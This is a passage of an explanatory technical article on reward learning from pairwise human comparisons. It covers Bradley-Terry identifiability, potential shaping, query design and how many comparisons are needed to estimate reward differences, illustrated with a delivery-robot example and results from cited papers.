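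Both problems disappear if the operator compares whole journeys that begin in the same place and her comparisons connect all possible journeys. In the L and R example, she could compare "left, then A" with "right, then A". The log-odds that she prefers the first journey are 1 − 3 = −2, so she prefers the second 88% of the time. This comparison joins the two parts of the graph and shows that the robot should turn right.

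The general proof is short. If the comparisons connect all the journeys from the start, the robot knows every return up to one shared constant. Its estimate for a journey $\tau$ is $R(\tau) + k$, with the same $k$ for all of them. A policy $\pi$ produces each journey with some probability $P(\tau \mid \pi)$, and these probabilities add up to 1. The robot's estimate of the policy's expected return is therefore

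$$\sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \pi)\,\big(R(\tau) + k\big) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \pi)\, R(\tau) + k.$$

Every policy gains the same $k$, so the best policy stays the best. The proof holds even when actions lead to random next states and trajectories differ in length.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) uses questions of this kind, drawing a starting state at random and then two trajectories from it. If there are several starting states and the operator never compares trajectories across them, the comparisons leave a separate additive constant in the reward undetermined for each starting state. These constants don't affect which policy is best, because the learner doesn't choose where it starts.

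The robot can know which policy is best and still be wrong about individual rewards. Suppose it overestimates the reward for turning left by 5 and underestimates the reward for every action in L by 5. Each journey through L then has the correct return, so comparing whole journeys cannot reveal the errors. The example has eight rewards, two for the turns and six for the actions that follow. The six possible journeys give only five independent differences, so three numbers remain undetermined. Without changing which journey is best, the robot can add one number to both turns, add another to all six later actions, and subtract any amount from every action in L while adding it to the left turn.

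### What stays unknown in general

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogued, for each source of data, which changes to the reward function leave the data the same even when the supply is unlimited. They did the same for the things a learner might compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. A source is good enough for computing one of these if every reward change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) follows the same approach for comparisons with four possible answers instead of two.

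The most important of these changes is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state, with zero for states where the task has ended. It then changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The robot's mistake about the left turn is an example without discounting. Its potential is 5 in L and zero elsewhere, which adds 5 to the turn into L and subtracts 5 from each action that leaves it. Along a journey of $n$ steps, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends:

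$$G'(\tau) = G(\tau) + \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $G$ is the return. Skalse and colleagues study endless trajectories with $\gamma$ below 1, so the term for the final state shrinks to nothing and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the potential has the same value in all starting states, every return shifts by the same amount.

This also explains why episode length matters. In a task that never ends, adding $c$ to every reward is the same as potential shaping with $\Phi(s) = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, so it can't change the best policy. In a task that can end, the potential must be zero at the end, so adding a constant is no longer potential shaping and may change the best policy.

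The catalogue includes the following results, which all assume unlimited data. A *fragment* is any finite piece of a trajectory. The demonstrator in the last row usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones.

| What the learner observes | What stays unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole trajectories from the start | Shaping with zero potential in every starting state, and steps that the learner can't reach |
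| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole trajectories from the start | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and steps that the learner can't reach |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of all possible fragments | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| The policy of a demonstrator who makes some errors | Any shaping, and any change that preserves the average reward of each action |

The first two rows show that, with unlimited answers, comparisons of whole trajectories give the same information as exact numerical returns, except for one constant that affects no decision. Skalse and colleagues emphasise that this strong result requires the learner to know the exact probability of every answer and the errors to follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Error-free comparisons do not, in general, guarantee that the learner can find an optimal policy.

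The result for fragments leaves no free constant, which seems to contradict the shift invariance at the start. The constant is fixed because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between fragments of different lengths. One step can be compared with an empty fragment, whose return is zero by definition, and this determines the step's reward. But an operator could hardly say whether driving down a street is better than an empty journey, unless doing nothing is one of the robot's real options.

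The last row matters when the learner uses the reward in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to a dry street or a flooded one, with equal probability. Demonstrations depend only on the average of the two rewards, so they can't reveal each reward separately. If the chance of flooding later changes, the learned average is wrong. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward with this ambiguity can be essentially arbitrary for every action whose outcome probabilities have changed. Comparisons of journeys avoid the problem because the operator judges each journey after seeing whether the street was flooded.

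Rewards learned from comparisons can also fail when the surroundings change. If the city opens a back lane into L, the robot has no comparison involving that lane. It may also have assigned some of the value of L's actions to the left turn, which the lane bypasses. Its total for a journey through the lane could then be wrong by any amount, even though its totals for all the old journeys were right.

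### The smallest set of questions

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) ask in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* how few comparisons are needed to identify the reward in every state of a task. They include states that a good policy would never visit, so that the reward remains useful if the task changes or another learner takes over. They acknowledge that this generally takes more comparisons than finding one good policy.

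Their task has $S$ states, $A$ actions and exactly $H$ decisions, called stages. The reward $r_h(s,a)$ lies between 0 and a maximum $R_{\max}$ and can depend on the stage $h$. They define the *compatible reward set* as all the reward functions that give the correct probability for every pair of trajectories:

$$\big\{\, r : P(\tau \succ \tau') = \sigma\big(R_r(\tau) - R_r(\tau')\big) \ \text{for all } \tau, \tau' \,\big\},$$

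where $R_r(\tau)$ is the return of $\tau$ under $r$. The learner's goal is to find this set, since no amount of data could single out one member of it. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the term *feasible set* for the rewards that fit the available feedback equally well.

Drago and colleagues first suppose that the operator reports the exact probability of her answer. They admit that nobody could do this, but the assumption separates the choice of questions from the noise. If two trajectories are identical except at stage $h$, where one contains the pair $(s,a)$ and the other contains $(s',a')$, the rewards at all other stages cancel and the log-odds equal $r_h(s,a) - r_h(s',a')$. Each stage therefore has its own comparison graph with $SA$ points, and connecting them takes $SA - 1$ lines.

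Every trajectory contains exactly one state-action pair from each stage, so adding a constant $c_h$ to all the rewards at stage $h$ raises every return by $c_h$. Comparisons therefore cannot identify these constants, even relative to one another. With $HSA$ unknown rewards and one free constant for each of the $H$ stages, the learner needs at least $H(SA-1)$ distinct comparisons. The constants do not change which policy is best, because every episode has the same length.

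For a task with three states, three actions and five stages, the minimum is 5 × 8 = 40 questions. It is this small because returns are assumed to be sums of rewards. Without that assumption, each of the 9⁵ = 59,049 trajectories could have a value unrelated to the others, and the operator would have to see each one in at least one comparison.

If she instead gives a single error-free answer to each question, the learner needs more questions and finds out less. It must at least put the state-action pairs of each stage in order. Drago and colleagues prove that a learner that fixes its questions in advance may need $HSA(SA-1)/2$ of them, one for every two state-action pairs in the same stage, or 180 in the example. It can't safely skip a comparison, because the two might be neighbours in the order, and then it couldn't work out from the other answers which one is higher.

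A learner that chooses each question after seeing the previous answers can ask fewer questions. If A beats B and B beats W, the learner doesn't need to compare A and W. The task becomes a sorting problem, and the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to $HSA \log_2(SA)$. Nine items have 362,880 possible orders, and 18 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 262,144, so in the worst case sorting one stage takes at least 19 questions and sorting five stages takes at least 95.

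Skipping one necessary question can cause a large error. Drago and colleagues measure the error as the distance between the set of rewards that fit the answers and the set that is truly compatible. For each reward function in either set, they find the closest one in the other, and then take the largest of these distances. If the missing question compares two neighbours in the order, the remaining answers allow either one to have a reward near 0 while the other has a reward near $R_{\max}$. The error can therefore reach $R_{\max}$, the largest possible. The theorem describes the worst case for error-free answers, and the error would be much smaller in many tasks. Under the Bradley-Terry model, removing a question from a minimal set also causes a serious problem, because it splits a stage's graph in two and the remaining comparisons can't determine the reward difference between the two parts.

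In practice, the operator gives noisy answers, so the learner has to estimate each probability by repeating the question, and its choice of questions matters. Drago and colleagues use *query chains*, which compare each state-action pair with the next one in a sequence. They rate a chain by its *index*, the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ among its questions, where $p$ is the probability that the first option wins. The index is at most 1/4, which it reaches when both options in every question are equally likely to win.

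At the depot, the chain A–B–W has two questions with $p$ = 73% and an index of 0.197. The chain A–W–B includes the comparison of A with W, where $p$ = 88%, so its index is 0.105. Both chains would identify the same differences if the probabilities were known. With noisy answers, the number of comparisons in the theorem grows with the inverse square of the index, so the same guarantee takes about 3.5 times as many comparisons for the second chain. The best chain follows the order of the rewards, so that each option is compared with those closest to it in reward. Drago and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since one might expect lopsided comparisons to reveal more about what a person wants. They suggest that it may be a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model for this purpose.

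The order of the rewards is unknown in advance, so the algorithm has to search for a good chain. It queries each pair in a stage in turn and keeps a range of plausible values of $p(1-p)$ for each. It discards a pair once even the most favourable chain containing it looks worse than a cautious estimate of the best chain. When the remaining uncertainty about the index is small enough, it picks a chain and repeats its comparisons until the reward estimates are accurate. The whole procedure needs on the order of $S^4A^4H/(\varepsilon^2 V_*^2)$ comparisons to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms, where $V_*$ is the index of the best chain. This holds if $R_{\max}$ isn't too large for the size of the task.

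Drago and colleagues measured how much repetition the noise requires by simulating an operator who followed the model exactly on random five-stage tasks. The recovered rewards led to nearly optimal policies. With three states, three actions and rewards up to 5, even the loosest accuracy setting gave an average return of 17.85, compared with an optimum of 17.88. But finding a good chain took an average of 4,300 rounds with rewards up to 1, and 191,250 rounds with rewards up to 5. Each round repeats every pair that the algorithm hasn't discarded. Accepting more uncertainty about the chain reduced the 191,250 rounds to 4,560 with almost no loss in the chain's quality. At least eight pairs remain in every round, so 4,560 rounds still require more than 36,000 answers, whereas 40 known probabilities would have been enough for the same task.

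The count of one constant per stage also depends on the learner being able to place any state-action pair at any stage of a trajectory, whether or not the robot could get there. Drago and colleagues name this as a limitation and leave to future work the case where the learner must reach each state by acting. In the L and R example, their method could use a comparison that includes a journey that turns left and then takes route A in R. That would separate the value of the left turn from the value of being in L and reduce the free numbers from three to two. A simulator could draw such a journey, but the operator would have to judge something that can't happen on the real map. Comparisons of real journeys leave the third number unknown, but the robot doesn't need it to choose the best journey on that map.

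## Why can perfectly consistent answers leave the best decision unknown?

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a robot can infer the size of a reward difference only from an operator's disagreements and changes of mind, so error-free answers give it only the order of the outcomes. That order is enough to choose between two certain outcomes. It may not be enough when an action can lead to several outcomes, because the robot then has to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss.

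### An even gamble

Suppose a parcel can arrive in the morning, the afternoon or the evening. The operator values a morning delivery at 1, an evening delivery at 0 and an afternoon delivery at $x$, somewhere in between. The main road always gets the parcel there in the afternoon. The canal path crosses a swing bridge, which is closed to the robot half the time. The robot arrives in the morning if it can cross and in the evening if it has to wait. The canal path's expected reward is therefore 0.5, and the main road's is $x$.

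The robot should take the canal path if $x$ is 0.3 and the main road if $x$ is 0.7. An operator who always picks the earlier delivery gives the same answers in both cases. She could repeat them a million times without helping the robot to decide. If her answers follow the logistic function, however, the two cases look different:

| Comparison | $x$ = 0.3 | $x$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon beats evening | 57% | 67% |
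| Morning beats afternoon | 67% | 57% |
| Morning beats evening | 73% | 73% |

In the first case she hesitates more between afternoon and evening, so those two must be closer in reward. The log-odds give $x$ exactly.

The robot learns less about the sizes of the gaps as the operator becomes more reliable. If every gap were ten times as large relative to her noise, with $x$ = 0.3, afternoon would beat evening 95% of the time, and morning would beat afternoon in all but about one comparison in 1,100. If every gap were a hundred times as large, she would practically never err, and the robot could learn only the order.

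The robot could avoid this problem by asking the operator to choose between the canal path, with its even odds, and the main road. A single error-free answer would show which to take, and the robot could find $x$ by varying the odds until she was indifferent. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) mentions choices between lotteries as a way to collect such information. But someone who compares two finished journeys doesn't see the odds.

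### Trade-offs without chance

A learner also faces trade-offs when it can't treat every situation separately. Whitfill and Slocum prove this with two language models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one. Two developers could agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would give identical comparisons but want different models, so no algorithm that sees only those comparisons can satisfy both.

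Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how large the resulting loss can be. In one of their examples, a model can't tell three queries apart and must use the same strategy for all of them. These numbers have the same structure:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

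Strategy C isn't the best on any query, but it has the highest total. If it earned only 0.1 on each query, every comparison would come out the same and its total would be the lowest. Standard training on such comparisons amounts to a Borda count, which gives each strategy a point for every rival it beats on each query. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so training picks A.

Zhao and colleagues prove that for any training method, there is some goal on which unlimited error-free comparisons still leave the model far from the best it could have become. The ratio between the best achievable performance and the model's grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often real tasks are like this. They suggest that backtracking, where a model goes back over its own reasoning, may be a strategy like C, because it is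 wasteful on easy problems and valuable on hard ones. When they used a language model as the annotator and gave it two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without, it usually preferred the one without.

### Two impossibility proofs

The gamble shows why learning algorithms need assumptions about the link function. Wang, Liu and Jin assume in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that the learner knows the link and that its slope stays above some positive number $\alpha$ over the whole range of possible differences. They justify these assumptions with two lemmas, whose proofs both use three final states, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, and two actions. Action $a$ leads to $s_1$ or $s_3$ at random, and action $b$ always leads to $s_2$.

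The lemma about slope uses a step function as the link, so the better state wins every comparison. Two sets of rewards fit these answers:

| | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | Expected reward of $a$ at even odds | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | $b$ |
| Second set | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 | $a$ |

This is the delivery problem on a different scale, with the afternoon's reward either two-thirds or one-third of the way from the evening's to the morning's. Wang and colleagues state the lemma for any link whose slope has no positive lower bound, but their proof requires the step to be flat on both sides. If the link rises everywhere, however slowly, exact probabilities still determine each difference. In practice, though, a slow rise is hard to detect. The logistic function's slope is 0.25 at a difference of zero and only 0.007 at five.

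The other lemma concerns an unknown link. Suppose $s_1$ beats $s_2$ in 70% of comparisons, $s_2$ beats $s_3$ in 80%, and $s_1$ beats $s_3$ in 90.3%. The logistic link explains these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A second link rises in a straight line with slope 1 up to a difference of 0.3 and with slope 0.516 after that. It explains the same figures with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let $a$ lead to $s_1$ with probability 0.61 and to $s_3$ with probability 0.39. Its expected reward is

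$$0.61 \times 0.847 - 0.39 \times 1.386 = -0.024$$

under the logistic link and

$$0.61 \times 0.2 - 0.39 \times 0.3 = 0.005$$

under the other. Action $b$ earns 0 in both cases, so the best action depends on which link is right. The published proof has the two probabilities the wrong way round, which makes $b$ better under both links, but swapping them repairs it.

With these two links, the example works only if $a$ reaches $s_1$ with a probability between 60% and about 62%. More extreme links would widen that range, at most to between 50% and 100%, because a larger gap produces a higher win rate under any increasing link. Here $s_2$ beats $s_3$ more often than $s_1$ beats $s_2$, so the gap between $s_2$ and $s_3$ must be the larger one. Whether to take the even gamble on the canal path depends only on which gap is larger. The robot could therefore choose correctly from the rates of 57%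 and 67% without knowing the link, provided the same link applies to both comparisons.

Comparing more outcomes can reveal more about their rewards. If a midday delivery beats an evening one exactly as often as a morning delivery beats a midday one, the midday reward is halfway between the other two under any increasing link. Finding the midpoint of each half gives the quarters, and so on. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves more generally that, for prompts with at least three possible responses, comparisons determine the rewards up to a common scale and a constant for each prompt if they are varied enough to combine small reward gaps with gaps of every other size. The three fixed states in the proof of Wang and colleagues don't provide that variety.

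Even when the Bradley-Terry formula fits the operator's answers perfectly, comparisons between guaranteed outcomes can't test how her values relate to the strengths in the formula. The robot's three options, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, have strengths of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. If her values are the logarithms of the strengths, an even gamble on A or W is worth 1, the same as B. If her values are the strengths, the gamble is worth 4.19 and B only 2.72. Her answers when comparing any two of the three options would be the same in both cases. Zhao and colleagues prove that training can still end far from the optimum when the values are the strengths, because the answers then determine only ratios within each query.

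### When the order is enough

Many choices involve no gamble. Sun and colleagues call a learned reward $\hat r$ order-consistent if it ranks every two options as the true reward $r$ does:

$$(\hat r_i - \hat r_j)(r_i - r_j) > 0.$$

This is enough to pick the best of several finished responses. Sun and colleagues assume only that people answer correctly more often when the gap between two responses is larger, without specifying the curve that relates accuracy to the gap. They can therefore replace the Bradley-Terry loss with an ordinary classifier that predicts from each response alone whether it won its comparison, and use the predicted log-odds as the score.

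A ranking is also enough for the robot if its actions always have the same results and the operator ranks whole journeys from the same start, because the robot can take the top-ranked journey. A ranking of single actions is less useful. If A beats B and B beats W, for example, A followed by W could still be worth more or less than B twice. The sizes of differences in reward also matter in the usual training of language models, because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting behaviour, and each gain in reward has to outweigh that penalty.

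### Learning without knowing the link

An algorithm can also skip the reward and improve the policy directly. Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO*, do this for a policy computed by a neural network with $d$ adjustable numbers, $\theta$. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a random direction $v$ and create a second policy with the numbers $\theta + \mu v$, where $\mu$ is small.
2. Run each policy $D$ times to make a batch of trajectories, and repeat this until there are $N$ pairs of batches.
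3. For each pair, ask a judge which batch has the higher average return.
4. If the second policy wins most of the $N$ votes, move $\theta$ a small step along $v$. Otherwise, move it the opposite way.

For small $\mu$, the difference between the two policies' expected returns is approximately

$$V(\theta + \mu v) - V(\theta) \approx \mu\, \nabla V(\theta) \cdot v,$$

where $\nabla V$ points in the direction of steepest improvement. The sign of the difference therefore shows whether $v$ leads uphill. The algorithm never needs the size of the difference, so it never has to invert the link.

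Zhang and Ying assume that the link is smooth, increases everywhere, treats the two options symmetrically and has a positive slope at zero. The expected return must also vary smoothly with $\theta$. After $T$ rounds with episodes of $H$ steps, they bound the expected length of $\nabla V$, ignoring constants and logarithms, by

$$\sqrt{d}\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right).$$

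The last term reflects policies too similar for the judge to tell apart reliably using batches of size $D$. The threshold $\varepsilon_D$ shrinks at least as fast as $H/\sqrt{D}$, so halving the last term may take batches 16 times as large. A small $\nabla V$ means that no slight change to the policy would help much, but a very different policy could still be better.

The smoothness assumption rules out the step function that Wang and colleagues use, but nothing in the list gives the learner the link function. Comparing batches gets around that problem. A judge who compares the average of 1,000 canal journeys with the average of 1,000 road journeys is in effect comparing 0.5 with $x$. The judge has already weighed the gamble, which the learner couldn't do from answers about single journeys.

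With batches of one, the majority can vote for the worse policy. In an example from Zhang and Ying, one policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise earns 5 one time in five and nothing the rest of the time. The second policy's expected return is $1 + \varepsilon$, so it is always better. But if $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, an error-free judge prefers its trajectory only 36% of the time, and a judge with logistic noise only 48%. The majority favours the better policy only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.375 with the error-free judge, or 0.277 with the noisy one.

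Large batches ask a lot of a person. The operator would have to watch many deliveries by each policy and average them on a numerical scale, although comparisons were supposed to spare her from using one. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not average large batches accurately, and their experiments use simulated judges. On two simulated robots, they compared their algorithm with ZPG, a similar method that assumes a logistic link. Changing the judges' link from logistic to linear had these effects on the final return:

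| Robot | Method | Logistic judges | Linear judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 |
| HalfCheetah | ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 |
| Hopper | Sign-SZPO | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| Hopper | ZPG | 3,079 | 2,831 |

Sign-SZPO lost much less from the change, even with batches of one. But these robots move almost deterministically, so a single run is nearly as informative as an average of several. In a small grid world with random moves, both methods reached similar returns under the linear link, though ZPG took longer.

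### What one unit of reward measures

Zhang and Ying write the Bradley-Terry model with an extra constant $\gamma$ for the judge's expertise:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(u_i - u_j)\big),$$

where $u$ is the value that the judge places on an option. The answers determine differences in the product $\gamma u$, which is the reward in log-odds units, but they can't separate its two factors. A lead of two units may mean that the operator cares a great deal or that she answers very carefully.

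Suppose two operators value an evening delivery at 0, an afternoon one at 0.3 and a morning one at 1. The first has a $\gamma$ of 1 and prefers morning to evening 73% of the time, while the second has a $\gamma$ of 3 and does so 95% of the time. The robot infers rewards of 0, 0.3 and 1 from the first operator and 0, 0.9 and 3 from the second. It takes the canal path either way, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy has the highest expected return.

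The scale can mislead when the noise varies between comparisons. If the second operator's $\gamma$ drops to 1 when she judges blurry night-time footage, the robot will give the same differences a third as much weight at night. Noise can also be low for reasons unrelated to importance. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases. If 99% do, each correction is worth 4.6 log-odds units, and a model that could make either two spelling corrections or the one medical correction would score higher by fixing the spelling. When the noise comes from disagreement between people, the units measure how widely people share a preference, and nearly everyone can share a preference about something trivial.

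The scale also matters when the learner weighs the inferred reward against something measured in other units. Suppose the robot subtracts a fixed penalty from the inferred reward for each unit of battery charge it uses. If the operator becomes three times as reliable, her inferred rewards triple while the battery penalty stays the same. The robot will then use more charge to deliver earlier, even though she values early deliveries no more than before.

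## How many comparisons does it take to measure one reward difference?

The robot would need unlimited answers to work out the exact difference in reward between A and B, so with a limited number it can only estimate it. The accuracy of the estimate depends as much on the size of the difference as on the number of answers.

### The information in one comparison

Suppose the operator compares A with B $m$ times and prefers A with probability $p$ each time, independently of her other answers. A's observed win rate then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. The robot takes the log-odds of this rate to estimate the reward difference $d$. The slope of the logistic function at $d$ is $p(1-p)$, so going backwards from rates to rewards divides a small error by $p(1-p)$:

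$$\mathrm{sd}(\hat d) \approx \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}}, \qquad \mathrm{var}(\hat d) \approx \frac{1}{m\,p(1-p)}.$$

Each comparison adds $p(1-p)$ to the reciprocal of the variance of the estimated reward difference. This amount, called the comparison's Fisher information, is highest, at 1/4, when the two options are evenly matched. The win rate is also noisiest for an even match, but the logistic function is steepest there, which more than makes up for the noise.

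A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard deviations. For a margin of half a unit, the robot needs

$$m \approx \frac{(1.96/0.5)^2}{p(1-p)} = 15.4\,\big(e^{d} + 2 + e^{-d}\big)$$

comparisons. With that margin, an estimate of 1 means that the true difference is probably between 0.5 and 1.5, or a win rate between 62% and 82%. Halving the margin would take four times as many comparisons.

| Reward difference | First option wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed | Expected losses |
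|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 61 | 31 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 78 | 21 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 146 | 17 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 340 | 16 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 870 | 16 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 2,310 | 15 |

### Why large differences cost so much

For large differences, the term $e^d$ dominates the formula, so each extra unit of difference multiplies the number of comparisons needed by almost 2.72. The last column shows why. When one option is far ahead, the robot can judge the size of the gap only from the rare upsets, and it needs to see about 15 of them. Upsets occur about once in 56 comparisons at a difference of 4 and once in 149 at a difference of 5.

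This effect is called saturation. Even 100 wins in 100 comparisons hardly distinguish a reward difference of 4 from one of 5, because that result has a 16% chance if the difference is 4 and a 51% chance if it is 5.

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace a known problem in the theory of language model training to the same division by the slope. The guarantees for earlier algorithms that collect comparisons during training required the number of comparisons to grow exponentially with the range of rewards. At an even match, misjudging the win rate by one percentage point changes the estimated reward difference by only 0.04 units, but mistaking 99.3% for 98.3% changes it by 0.9. Chen and colleagues expect this to matter for questions with a single correct solution, where one response can beat another almost every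 time. Their algorithm avoids the exponential growth, partly by periodically updating the policy that supplies responses for comparison.

### Comparisons that measure a weight

When the robot uses a reward model, an even match isn't always the most informative comparison. Suppose the operator's dislike of pedestrians has already been measured, and the robot has to estimate the weight $w$ she gives to each minute. If two journeys differ only by $x$ minutes, one comparison carries information $x^2\,p(1-p)$ about $w$. Liu and colleagues give the formula for any number of features. A comparison is informative if the options' features differ a lot and the answer is still uncertain.

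These two aims conflict when the journeys differ in only one respect. With the earlier weight of −0.2 per minute, a one-minute difference gives information of only 0.25, because the journeys are nearly the same. A 30-minute difference gives only 2.2, because the answer is nearly certain. Information is highest, at 11.0, when the difference is about 12 minutes and the operator picks the shorter journey 92% of the time.

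The conflict eases if the journeys also differ in a second way that offsets the first. A journey that takes 10 minutes longer but passes four fewer pedestrians is an even match under the earlier weights, and her answer helps the robot estimate how many extra minutes she would accept to pass one fewer pedestrian. One such pair can't determine both weights, so the robot needs several kinds of comparison. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) likewise recommends, for reward models of language, that the pairs cover a wide range of differences and have win probabilities not too close to 0 or 1.

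### Going through an intermediate option

Suppose a punctual delivery is worth 4, a late one 2, and a delivery to the wrong address 0. Measuring the difference between the first and last directly takes 870 comparisons. The robot could instead measure the two gaps of 2 and add them.

The errors of the two estimates are independent, so their variances add. Each leg can therefore have only half the variance allowed for the total. This takes twice the 146 comparisons in the table, or about 293 per leg. The two legs together take about 585 comparisons, a third fewer than the direct route.

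Adding more intermediate options eventually increases the number of comparisons needed. With $k$ equal legs, each leg needs $k$ times the number in the table for a gap of that size, so the total is $k^2$ times the table's number. Four legs of 1 would take about 1,250 comparisons, more than either of the other two plans.

A midpoint starts to help when its cost equals that of the direct comparison:

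$$4\,\big(e^{d/2} + 2 + e^{-d/2}\big) = e^{d} + 2 + e^{-d}.$$

If $c = e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2}$, the right-hand side is $c^2$ and the equation becomes $4(c+2) = c^2$. Its positive solution is $c = 2 + \sqrt{12} \approx 5.46$, which gives $d \approx 3.3$. At that difference, the better option wins about 96.5% of direct comparisons. The intermediate option doesn't have to be halfway. If it splits a difference of 4 into gaps of 1 and 3, and two-thirds of the comparisons go to the larger gap, the total is about 740 comparisons.

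The robot can also combine direct and indirect evidence. Fang and colleagues describe the information in a set of comparisons as a weighted graph, where each line has weight $m\,p(1-p)$. The weights combine like conductances in an electrical circuit. In the earlier depot example, with 100 comparisons of each pair, the direct line between A and W has a weight of 10.5, and the path through B adds 9.8. The total of 20.3 gives a margin of 0.43 units for the difference between A and W.

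The break-even point of 3.3 charges the whole cost of the legs to one difference. If the robot also wants to know the middle option's reward, going through it pays off sooner. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The semi-algebraic geometry of optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model*, study how to divide a fixed number of comparisons so that the joint uncertainty about all the rewards is as small as possible. In a chain of options, a direct comparison of $i$ and $j$ isn't worth including if

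$$\frac{1}{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})} \ge \sum_{\text{links between } i \text{ and } j} \frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

For three evenly spaced options, this happens once the outer two are about 2.1 units apart. The robot's A and W are 2 apart, so comparing them directly is still barely worthwhile. Kahle and colleagues also prove that if the best design uses as few pairs as possible, those pairs form a chain, like the query chains of Drago and colleagues. In an example with four options, spreading comparisons evenly over all six pairs takes up to twice as many comparisons as the best chain when the gaps are large. Choosing the right design requires a rough idea of the rewards, so Kahle and colleagues suggest running a small screening experiment first.

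### Finding the better option

If the robot only has to choose between A and B, it doesn't need to know the size of the difference. The next table shows how many comparisons it takes for a majority vote to be right about 95% of the time, and how many it takes to measure the difference to within half a unit.

| Reward difference | To find the better option | To measure the difference |
|---|---|---|
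| 0.1 | 1,080 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 65 |
| 1 | 11 | 78 |
| 2 | 3 | 146 |
| 4 | 1 | 870 |

The two costs move in opposite directions. Large differences are easy to detect and hard to measure, while very small ones are hard to detect. Xing proves that the second problem is unavoidable. To pick the better option with an error probability of at most $\alpha$, any method needs at least

$$\frac{2(1-2\alpha)^2}{d \tanh(d/2)}$$

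comparisons, where $\tanh$ is the hyperbolic tangent. For small differences this grows as $1/d^2$. At a difference of 0.1 and an error probability of 5%, it is 324. Xing treats $d$ as the difference in value multiplied by the attention the person pays to it, so halving her attention roughly quadruples the number of answers needed when $d$ is small. But if two options are really only a tenth of a unit apart, picking the wrong one costs only a tenth of a unit, so a learner will rarely want to spend 1,000 answers on the choice.

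The table also assumes that the robot knows the size of the difference in advance. One answer is right 98% of the time at a difference of 4, but a robot that has seen one answer can't tell whether the difference is 4 or 0.1. So it has to keep asking until the evidence is strong enough whatever the difference is, which takes more comparisons.

Ranking many items can also take few comparisons per item. In comparative judgement, teachers rank essays by comparing them in pairs. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 101 datasets which suggested that about ten comparisons per essay are generally enough for a reliable scale, meaning one where most of the variation in the estimated scores reflects real differences between the essays. If each comparison carries information of 0.2, ten comparisons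 give an essay's score a margin of error of about 1.4 units. When the true scores have a standard deviation of 2, about 89% of the variation in the estimated scores then reflects real differences.

Errors that barely affect a ranking can badly distort a measured reward difference. In simulations with moderate noise, Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of the answers with random choices, and the rankings got only slightly worse. For a pair with a reward difference of 4, the same replacement would lower the win rate from 98.2% to 83.7%. The better option would still win easily, but the measured difference would shrink from 4 to 1.6, however many answers the robot collected.

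### Picking the best of many

The robot can find the best of ten routes without ranking the other nine. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies the general problem of finding the best $k$ of $n$ options with error probability at most $\delta$. The learner chooses each pair after seeing the previous answers and decides when to stop.

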